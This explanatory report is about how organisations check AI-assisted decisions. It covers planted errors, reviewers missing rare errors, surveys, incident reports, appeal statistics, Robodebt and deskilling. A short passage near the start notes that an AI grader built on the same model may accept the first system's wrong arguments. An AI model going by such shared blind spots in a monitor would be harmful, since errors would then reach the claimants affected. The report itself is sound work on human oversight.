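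A grader is most likely to share the first system's errors if both use the same model, because it may accept the same wrong argument. A model from another company may still share some errors, since the two may have learned from similar text, and both will be misled if the claimant's file lacks a payslip. For some tasks, a conventional program is a better check. For example, a calculator that applies the benefit rules to the claimant's recorded income would not share a language model's tendency to produce plausible but wrong sums.

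Using the grader to choose which cases experts examine is safer than letting it decide which outputs are right. Suppose it flags 900 of the 9,900 passed outputs, and experts check 200 flagged outputs and 100 unflagged ones. If the flagged group contains 15 of the 20 missed errors, as in the stratified example, the experts will find no errors only about 2 percent of the time. If the grader tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the first system and flags only 3 of the 20, they will find none about 39 percent of the time. The office might then be reassured by a clean result, although just as many errors got through.

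The office can test for this by giving the grader adjudicated cases that the first system got wrong, including some where officials missed the error, and calculating the grader's hit rate on them. As with human reviewers, high overall agreement with the experts would not show that the grader catches errors. The office has to repeat this test too; COSO remarks that monitoring systems need monitoring.

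### Sampling again after a change

A sample is evidence about the workflow that produced it. When auditors decide how much new evidence they need, PCAOB tells them to consider changes in the number or type of transactions, in the people who perform a control, and in the process around it. AI adds changes that are harder to notice. COSO mentions new prompts, new data sources and vendor updates, some of which arrive without visible notice. In the contract example, quarterly monitoring showed that an update to the text-recognition software had made the results worse, and the team reversed it within 24 hours.

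If the benefits office has 299 clean cases from before a model update, it should not add them to the cases it checks afterwards. The new model's errors may be different or more persuasive, and officials may take time to learn what to look for. Requiring 59 clean cases after every change could become expensive, since monthly updates would mean 708 cases a year. The office could reserve the full sample for changes that affect the AI's errors, what officials see or how much time they have, and check fewer cases after minor ones. It will need advance notice of updates, which it can require in the vendor's contract.

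The timing of the checks matters even when nothing has changed. Officials who know that the audit takes place every March may be more careful in March. The PCAOB asks auditors to keep their testing unpredictable by varying its timing, type and amount from year to year. The benefits office could do the same by drawing a few cases at random every week without telling officials which ones.

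## What do planted errors reveal about reviewers?

A benefits office can plant 59 known errors in its officials' work and count how many they catch, instead of searching thousands of outputs for the 59 real errors it needs.

Planted errors also show how well officials catch mistakes with their normal workload and attention, because the errors appear unannounced among real cases. Officials might take extra care in an announced test.

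### Threat image projection

The best-known programme of this kind runs at airports, where security officers called screeners check X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Real threats are so rare that an airport could not use them to measure how many a screener misses. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, which adds fictional threats to the images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe the usual system:

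1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray images of threats.
2. During a normal shift, the software randomly selects some passengers' bags and merges a threat into each image, adjusting its colour and brightness to match.
3. The screener decides whether the image shows a threat, and the software records a hit or a miss.
4. The screener gets feedback. After a hit, a message explains that the threat was fictional.
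5. The airport calculates each screener's hit rate. Under EU rules, a screener below the minimum must take extra training and pass an image test before returning to work.

The threat exists only in the image, so a miss endangers nobody.

The hit rate is informative only if the fictional threats look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 24 percent to have a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They judged 26 percent to show something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. In total, 34 percent had at least one of these problems. The share was 65 percent for threats the software put among loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those it put in a bag.

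Screeners at that airport caught 88 percent of the fictional threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such figures probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch, because the unrealistic images should be easier to spot. But they cite evidence that screeners with higher scores do better on a certification test, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real bombs would get through. The ratings of realism are uncertain too, since screeners rarely see a real bomb and may not know exactly what one looks like on an X-ray.

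### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in 100 did.

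Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found that mammogram readers missed more cancers in the clinic than when they saw the same cancers in a test where cancer was common, according to HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The largest gap was in a screening game, where players found most of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but few of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

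| Task | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools among other objects | 7% | 30% |
| Cancers in mammograms | 12% | 30% |
| Illegal items in a screening game | 8% | 73% |

The effect appears to come mainly from a change in the reviewer's threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other items, measured by d', did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because there were signs that journals favour small studies with large effects.

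Some researchers have proposed simpler explanations. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people who rarely see a target get used to answering "no" too quickly. Participants who could correct their last answer caught many of their mistakes. An employer could easily test this by adding an undo button. But haste probably isn't the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in later experiments that made people wait before answering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, shorter stints of reviewing might help more than telling people to be suspicious.

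Most of this research is about finding objects in pictures. A lawyer who checks an AI-drafted contract also has to follow an argument, and the rarity of errors may affect that work differently.

### When an AI removes most errors first

Adding an AI check before human review can make errors rare in the work that reviewers see. Suppose a benefits office drafts 10,000 letters, 1,000 of them with errors, and the officials who read them all miss 15 percent of the errors. Claimants then receive 150 wrong letters. If an AI checker first fixes 900 of the errors, only one letter in 100 is still wrong when the officials read them. Claimants would then receive 15 wrong letters if the officials still missed 15 percent, or 30 if the rarity of errors doubled their miss rate to 30 percent.

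The office is much better off with the checker in either case. But if it relied on the officials' old hit rate, it would expect to send half as many wrong letters as it actually does.

For the same reason, a test with many planted errors can overstate everyday vigilance. Suppose an official takes a test in which half the letters are wrong. She catches 80 percent of the errors and objects to 10 percent of the sound letters, which gives a d' of 2.12. In ordinary weeks, experts who check the letters she rejects find that she objects to only 3 percent of sound letters. If her ability is the same but her threshold has moved, the formula for d' gives her everyday hit rate:

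z(everyday hit rate) = d' + z(everyday false-alarm rate) = 2.12 − 1.88 = 0.24

This corresponds to a hit rate of about 60 percent, well below the 80 percent in the test. The estimate depends on the assumptions behind d' and on her being as attentive at work as in the test, so it may still be too high. A much higher false-alarm rate in the test than at work suggests that the test overstates a reviewer's hit rate at work.

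Threat image projection partly avoids this problem because it runs all the time. The fictional threats make threats more common than they would otherwise be, but screeners are tested under the same conditions in which they normally work. An office that plants errors for one month and then stops learns only how officials perform while errors are being planted.

### Do planted errors make reviewers better?

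If rarity makes people miss errors, planting more errors might make them miss fewer. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, using students who looked for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10 percent of 150 ordinary displays. The researchers mixed in 50 displays with planted targets, 80 percent of them one letter and 20 percent the other.

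On the ordinary displays, the hit rate for the more frequently planted letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. For the other letter it rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could be chance. False alarms stayed below 2 percent. In an earlier experiment, people got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had been seeing most often, which may explain the difference.

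Planted targets made up a quarter of the displays in these experiments, far more than would be practical in most workplaces. A programme that plants one error in every 200 cases may measure vigilance well without improving it much.

Evidence from working professionals is mixed. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the newly trained screeners in the 2013 study viewed five sets of images, with banned objects common only in the fourth. They detected a larger share of the objects in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that such bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each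 scan. A hospital that already uses two readers may therefore detect few more cancers by planting cases, though it would still learn what its readers miss.

The effect of feedback depends on which cases it covers. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case was associated with a larger low-prevalence effect, probably because most of the feedback confirms that no target was there. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted targets, which may instead make targets seem more common. Planting targets helped even without feedback, but they still recommend giving feedback, especially after a miss, because it ensures that the person sees the target. An employer could therefore show reviewers each planted error soon after they decide the case, without confirming every correct approval.

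### Fault seeding in software

Software engineers also plant faults in programs to test how well their checks work. Gan and Gan cite a 1978 paper by DeMillo and colleagues for the practice. The results can also be used to estimate how many real faults remain:

estimated real faults = real faults found × faults planted ÷ planted faults found

Suppose an AI tool writes a large change to a payment program, and an engineer plants 20 faults in a copy of it. The reviewers find 15 of the planted faults and 30 real ones. If they found the same share of the real faults, 75 percent, the change contains about 40 real faults, and about 10 remain undiscovered.

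The estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted faults, chance variation in how many the reviewers find could put the total anywhere from about 33 to 59. The estimate also assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. Planted faults that are easier to find than real ones make a program look safer than it is. If the reviewers had found only half of the real faults, for example, 30 would remain instead of 10.

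### Planting errors in AI output

Before planting errors in AI output, an organisation has to decide which errors its reviewers must catch. A benefits office might choose wrongly stopped payments, wrong amounts and forged documents. Gan and Gan point out that planted errors show only how well reviewers detect the kinds planted, so the office should start with the errors that would do the most harm rather than those easiest to write.

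Realistic errors are easier to collect than to invent, so the office can take mistakes that the AI made and experts caught, then change the names, dates and amounts. A language model could produce variations, but its errors may share a style that officials learn to recognise. Experts should confirm that each planted error is wrong and that the official could detect it from the file. Afterwards, the office can ask officials to rate a sample for realism, as the airport screeners did.

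The office should also plant wrong AI advice, because people who do a task well alone can fail at it when the AI misleads them. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated their concern about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. With the most accurate AI predictions, they distinguished emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 percent better than without AI. With the most misleading predictions, they did 96 to 120 percent worse. Nurses handled some of these cases easily without AI, so a test that planted only difficult cases, without wrong advice, would have missed this weakness. The developers of the testing method wrote the article and argue for the method's wider use. Participants also knew they were in a study.

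The benefits office could use four kinds of planted case:

| Planted case | Right response | What the wrong response shows |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-drafted letter with a wrong amount | Correct it | The official missed an error in the content |
| AI advice to stop a payment, although a payslip shows it is due | Overrule the advice | The official accepted wrong advice |
| A forged payslip that the AI marks as sound | Question it | The official missed a problem that the AI had not flagged |
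| A sound claim with correct advice | Approve it | The official raised a false alarm |

As with live claims, the office can hide the AI's advice at random on the second and third kinds of case to see how much the advice misleads officials.

#### How many to plant

Planting errors at a low rate keeps the work close to normal and wastes less time. Suppose ten officials each handle 1,200 claims a month, and the office plants an error in one claim in 200. That gives 60 planted errors a month across the team, but only six per official. After a month, the team result is informative but an individual result isn't, because an official who catches five out of six could have a true hit rate anywhere from 36 to more than 99 percent. The office would need about ten months to collect results on 60 planted errors for one official.

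Reviewers also have to be tested on sound cases, because officials who know about the programme might reject more cases of both kinds. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 errors and 100 sound cases give d' a standard error of about 0.25 for reviewers who catch half the errors and wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases. With 400 sound cases, the standard error falls to 0.16. Ordinary work supplies plenty of sound cases, though experts have to confirm that they are sound.

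#### Keeping planted errors out of real decisions

A planted error in a letter can reach a claimant if an official approves it, whereas an airport's fictional threat disappears from the screen. The safest method is to plant complete fictional cases with no real claimant. Some airports could use a similar method, with experts combining images of a bag and a threat in advance and checking that the result looks real. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that this works only where screeners cannot see that the actual bag differs from the one in the image. A benefits official who telephones a fictional claimant will also discover the test.

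If the office uses a real claim, it should plant the error in a copy and process the real claim separately. The software should hold every planted case whatever the official decides, and a second check should block any marked case from leaving the office. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the planted cases and confirm each day that all of them have been withdrawn. Hospitals need to be especially careful, because a colleague may act on a false entry in a real patient's record before anyone removes it. In software development, the release system should reject the copy that contains planted faults.

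Catching a planted error can also cause harm. An official who spots a forged payslip might report the claimant for fraud, so the system should reveal the test as soon as she flags it. The office must keep planted cases out of its statistics and any data it uses to train the AI.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a good score on planted errors may not show how well reviewers catch other errors. Experiments by Becker and colleagues support this objection, since planting one letter did not help people find the other. The screening game suggests that players can do well on common items while missing most of the rarest ones. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting a variety of weapons might make people better at noticing weapons in general, but nobody has established this. An office can rotate the kinds of error it plants and use random samples of live cases to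 find kinds it had not thought of.

Staff may also learn to recognise the planted errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite an ethnographic study by Bassetti in which screeners recognised some fictional threats because they looked artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues also interviewed nine screeners, none of whom had noticed clues outside the image, such as a delay while the software worked. In an office, the clue might be a claim number out of sequence or a name that keeps reappearing. The office can check for this by comparing hit rates for planted and real errors of the same kind. If officials catch 90 percent of planted wrong amounts but only 60 percent of real ones, they may have learned to recognise the planted ones, or the planted ones may be too easy.

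Covert tests can also make staff feel spied on, though evidence from airports is somewhat reassuring. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which screeners said threat image projection made their job more engaging, and detection rose at airports that adopted it compared with those that had not. But testing is normal in security work, and screeners know the programme exists. Neither finding shows how doctors, lawyers or benefits officials would react, or whether people who fail the tests trust their employer less afterwards.

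An employer can tell staff that it plants errors, why, who sees the results and how long it keeps them, and still surprise reviewers by keeping the individual cases secret. It can agree these rules with staff representatives before it starts. A low score should first lead to feedback or training, as it does for EU screeners, though a screener who must pass a test before returning to work still faces a penalty.

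Reporting only team results would reduce the threat to individuals, but it could hide one official who misses most errors. The employer could keep individual results for training and wait until it has enough of them before drawing conclusions about anyone. It should also look at who misses each planted error. If nine officials out of ten miss the same one, the cause is more likely to be the screen, the workload or the AI's advice, and retraining the nine would not fix that.

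## What can operators and affected people report that test results miss?

If nine out of ten officials miss the same planted error, the benefits office still has to find out why. The officials may be able to explain it at once. Perhaps the payslip opens in a separate window that takes 20 seconds to load, and officials with 60 alerts a day don't wait for it.

People can also report failures that nobody thought to test for. The National Academies describe an AI system that detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, about as accurately as human specialists under controlled conditions. It proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of conditions in and around the clinics that researchers discovered only in the field.

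Reports are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because people choose whether to make them. An employer can use reports to learn which problems exist, and samples of cases to learn how often they occur.

### Who can report what

| Source | What they can reveal | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and overseers | Workload, workarounds, pressure to approve | Errors they never noticed |
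| People subject to decisions | Wrong facts about them, and the harm that followed | How the office reached the decision, or that it used AI |
| Managers | Conflicts between targets, staffing and careful review | What staff do to meet the targets |
| Downstream users, who work with the output | Rework, missing information, confusing results | Why the output was wrong |

A workaround is an unofficial way of getting the job done. Suppose the office's software warns managers about any approval made in under ten seconds. Officials may respond by opening each file, waiting ten seconds and approving it unread. An auditor who looks only at how long files were open would see an improvement, but any of the officials could explain the workaround.

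Overseers can also describe what makes their job hard to do well. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held four workshops in which people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear role, more insight into how the AI graded, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers. The groups then designed paper mock-ups of a better screen. These can guide design, but they don't show that such a screen would help anyone catch more errors.

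### Workload, trust and situation awareness

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate it from 0 to 100 on six scales. They then compare the scales in all 15 possible pairs, choosing the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it.

workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

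An official who has spent a morning reviewing fraud alerts might answer like this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 |
| Frustration | 60 | 2 |
| Performance (higher means worse) | 40 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

Her workload is 1,140 ÷ 15, or 76. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain average, which here is only 58 because physical demand counts as much as time pressure. No single score marks overload for everyone, so the index is most useful for tracking changes, such as before and after the office raises its daily quota. The separate ratings also matter, because high time pressure suggests a different remedy from high frustration.

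Trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements such as "the system is reliable". A high score is good only if the system deserves that trust, and as Lee pointed out, people's stated trust often does not predict how much they rely on the system. The answers are more useful if the office asks about particular kinds of case. If officials trust the AI equally on regular and irregular incomes, but it makes five times as many errors on irregular ones, they probably do not know that it is less reliable there. The office can then check whether they also accept more wrong advice on those claims.

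Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Asking people to rate their own awareness is flawed because someone who has missed a problem doesn't know it. A common alternative is to pause a simulation at random moments, blank the screens and ask questions with known answers. A control-room operator might have to give the pressure in a tank, say whether it is normal and predict whether it will pass the limit within five minutes. An operator who gets the first question right and the third wrong has read the display without grasping the trend.

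This method needs a simulator or a task that can be stopped safely, and people who expect questions may memorise readings they would normally look up. It is also less suited to work on files, because a benefits official who can't recall the income on a payslip may still have checked it properly a minute earlier.

### Incident reports and override codes

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to confidentially report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, although the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, pays for it. NASA's analysts can call the reporter for more detail before they remove identifying information. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents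 or crimes.

Two features of the system would suit AI oversight. The body that receives the reports has no power to punish the reporter, and it asks for reports of errors that someone caught in time. An official who nearly stopped a family's payments on the AI's wrong advice has useful information even though no harm followed. In a small office, colleagues may recognise the reporter from the details of the case, so an outside body may have to collect the reports and combine them before managers see them.

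The National Academies recommend keeping an incident repository for every AI system, where users and supervisors can record wrong, unusual or unexpected behaviour, and routinely analysing the reports. They also recommend asking users for feedback regularly, including after software updates. A rise in the number of reports is hard to interpret, though, because the system may have got worse or staff may have come to believe that reporting was safe.

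Override codes provide similar information during ordinary work. When an official overrules the AI, she picks a reason from a list, such as a wrong fact, a missing document, a misapplied rule or outdated data. Fifty overrides coded "outdated data" in one week might help the office find a broken data link with the tax authority. The codes cover only errors that officials noticed, and busy officials may pick whichever reason is first on the list. To avoid discouraging overrides with extra paperwork, the office can keep the list short and let officials mark an approval as doubtful with one click.

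### Why people misjudge the effect of AI on their own work

Staff can describe a slow screen or an impossible quota from direct experience. But to estimate how much time the AI saves them, they have to imagine doing the same work without it, and they can be badly wrong.

The best-known evidence is a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. The table shows the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

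| Estimate of the time with AI allowed | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Result of the trial | 119 |

The developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had increased their time by 19 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39). The developers also recorded how long they spent on each task, usually while recording their screens. The trial doesn't discredit every kind of self-report, because the developers logged their time well enough for a comparison even though they misjudged AI's effect on it.

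People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which developers finished a simple standard task 56 percent faster but estimated their gain at about 35 percent. An employer therefore cannot correct its staff's estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

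The 2025 slowdown result is out of date, because it involved tools from February to June of that year. METR (2026) reported a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task times by an estimated 18 percent among ten developers from the first trial (the interval runs from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase). Among 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 percent (from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase). METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but says its data can't reliably show how much.

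METR learned of the main flaw in its later trial by asking the developers. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial probably missed tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Others had trouble logging their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. The first trial may have had some of the same problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had held back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

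The wording of a survey can bias its results. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found that 71 percent of results based on developers' perceptions were positive, compared with 55 percent of those based on objective measures. They point out that many questionnaires ask whether people agree that AI improved their productivity. Someone who disagrees may mean that nothing changed or that the work got slower. An employer can avoid this ambiguity by offering answers from "much slower" to "much faster", with "no change" in the middle.

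A survey of operators should also ask about speed and value separately. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, run between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. AI may lead people to do quick extra tasks, such as building a dashboard, that matter little to the project. METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate and suggests also asking managers, who may judge value more soberly. The sample was also far from random, and only about 2 percent of the people emailed took part.

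The same problem affects estimates of how fast AI developers are improving their own products. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff in informal polls estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

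### Why appeal figures mislead

People subject to a decision often know facts that are not in the overseer's file, such as a job that ended last month. They can complain about how the office treated them or appeal to have the decision changed. Many people with good grounds never appeal, so a low appeal rate is not reliable evidence of good decisions, although offices tend to treat it that way. People may not know that the decision was wrong, may lack the time or documents, or may fear making things worse. Those who do appeal are more likely to have an adviser, confidence with paperwork or a lot of money at stake.

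Consider two hypothetical benefits offices that each stop 10,000 payments, and suppose that the tribunal decides every appeal correctly.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 2,000 (20%) | 200 (2%) |
| Wrong decisions appealed | 100 (5%) | 100 (50%) |
| Right decisions appealed | 80 (1%) | 80 (0.8%) |
| Total appeals | 180 (1.8%) | 180 (1.8%) |
| Successful appeals | 100 (56%) | 100 (56%) |
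| Wrong decisions never appealed | 1,900 | 100 |

Both offices could announce that the tribunal overturned only 1 percent of their decisions, although office A makes ten times as many errors. A critic could point out that 56 percent of appeals succeeded, which greatly overstates the error rate in both. The true rate depends on a figure that the offices do not have:

error rate = successful appeals ÷ (all decisions × share of wrong decisions that people appeal)

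Experts can find the errors that nobody appealed by rechecking a random sample of the other 9,820 decisions. In a sample of 300, they would find about 58 errors at office A and about three at office B.

Successful appeals still have to be read individually because they succeed for different reasons. Some succeed because the claimant produced a new document, which does not mean that the official misjudged the original file. Others reveal a fault in the method that may have affected thousands of decisions.

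### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, had that kind of fault. It was automated but used no machine learning. According to The New Daily (2023), the scheme calculated fortnightly earnings from the tax office's annual income data and automatically issued debt notices to people who had received welfare payments.

Averaging fails when income varies. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income every fortnight she was on benefits, and to owe money.

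People complained that they did not owe the debts, and some took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. In 2017 the tribunal ruled that the debts were not legally enforceable and that the method of calculating them was inaccurate and unreliable. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that 220 rulings at the tribunal's first level had found such debts invalid. He said the government appealed none of them to the second level, where the findings would have become public.

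The reasoning in those 220 rulings should have stopped the scheme, because the objection to averaging also applied to many people who had not appealed. A manager who looked only at the percentage might have felt reassured, since the scheme affected hundreds of thousands of people.

A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported in July 2023. According to The Canberra Times, it found that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging incomes. By not appealing, the Department of Social Services also avoided the bad publicity an appeal would have brought. The Commission criticised a minister for using the media in a way that discouraged criticism and undermined the credibility of complaints. Overall, it found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

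Staff had raised concerns too. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes an assistant director who objected in 2014 that the proposal was going ahead without testing. Other public servants told the royal commission that they felt silenced when they spoke up, and some left the public service.

Part of the failure was that rulings went unread. The manager of the appeals branch told the Commission that she had not read the crucial 2017 ruling, and that her branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year, which is about 33 per person. Even if nobody had time for that, one trained reader could have separated the rulings that rejected the method from those about a single claimant's evidence.

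The Federal Court later said that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or, where it disagreed, appealing them to a court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes this passage as a lesson for other agencies. The Royal Commission recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal cases to departments' attention, and the Australian Government accepted all the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. In March 2026 Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, was still calling for a law on how the public service uses automated decisions.

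### Do staff feel safe overruling the AI?

An overseer who expects trouble for overruling the AI may approve outputs she doubts. IBM, which sells AI products and advice on adopting them, surveyed 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources and other senior workforce executives worldwide through its in-house research institute, the IBM Institute for Business Value. People Matters reports that 43 percent of the employees said they were likely to be blamed when decisions involving AI went wrong. Among the executives, 41 percent believed that employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding AI recommendations.

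The second figure is the executives' opinion of how their staff feel, and employees themselves might give a higher or lower figure. Neither figure shows how often people approve outputs against their own judgement, which can only be found by measuring how often they override the AI. The survey also found that 42 percent of employees said AI increased their workload or created tasks that often go unrecognised. Checking outputs is one such task, and staff have less reason to do it carefully if their targets leave no time for it.

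An employer can get more useful answers by asking its own staff about events instead of feelings. For example, it could ask whether they approved an output last month that they believed was wrong. Few may admit this, even in an anonymous survey, but a method called randomised response gives them more protection. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but the employer can estimate the overall share:

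true share = 2 × share answering "yes" − 1

If 62 percent of 200 staff answer "yes", about 24 percent approved an output they believed was wrong. The coin adds so much chance variation that the true share could be about 13 points higher or lower. The method therefore suits large organisations better than small teams.

### From a report to a decision

Someone has to be responsible for each report and decide what to do about it. Suppose an official reports that the AI counted a claimant's one-off holiday pay as regular monthly income. The office retrieves the file, the AI's output and a copy of what the official saw, and its experts confirm the error. The office then searches for other claims with holiday pay and finds 240. Experts check a random 60 of them and find 18 wrong decisions, which suggests about 72 in all. That justifies checking the other 180 and repaying everyone affected, including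 those who never complained.

The office can then turn the report into a test case by removing the personal details and changing the amounts, and run it again before every software update. It can also plant similar cases in officials' work to see whether they notice the error.

A test case does not fix the cause, so the office could also have the software ask whether a payment is one-off before it calculates the monthly income. The office should then sample claims with holiday pay again, because officials may learn to click through the question.

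Sometimes the office will reasonably refuse a request. Suppose an official asks the office to hide the AI's advice until she has recorded her own judgement, but it has already tried this, and the change added four minutes per claim without improving accuracy. The office should record that evidence, who made the decision and what would make it reconsider, such as a new version of the AI. Someone other than the system's owner should review the refusal, because the owner has an interest in keeping the system running. If the dispute is about whether the system is lawful, as it was with Robodebt, the office should ask a court to settle it.

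## Do people lose skill when AI does the routine work?

People who misjudge how much time AI saves them may also fail to notice that they are getting worse at working without it. In a survey of US health workers reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether this happens in medicine, and their results conflict.

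### Losing a skill, never learning it and learning it wrongly

Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, distinguish deskilling from never-skilling (failing to acquire a skill) and mis-skilling (acquiring a flawed one). The table applies these terms to a benefits office whose AI calculates claimants' incomes.

| Problem | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | An official used to calculate irregular incomes by hand and no longer can | She does worse without the AI than she once did |
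| Never-skilling | An official who joined after the AI arrived never learned how | He does worse without the AI than people who trained without it |
| Mis-skilling | An official learned from a faulty AI that one-off holiday pay is regular income | She makes the AI's mistakes even when it is off |

There is little evidence on mis-skilling. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than they were with no explanation. The students' confidence also stopped matching how often they were right. But the experiment covered only a single interaction with the AI, so it does not show that the students applied the wrong lesson to later cases.

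People can also do worse without the AI because they have stopped looking as hard, even though they still have the skill. The difference matters to an employer because practice restores a lost skill but may not help someone who could do the job and isn't trying. Either cause could explain the results of the best-known study of deskilling in medicine.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

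Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI colonoscopy tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, to give doctors time to adjust. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

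| | Before AI | After its introduction, AI off | After its introduction, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With an adenoma or cancer | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

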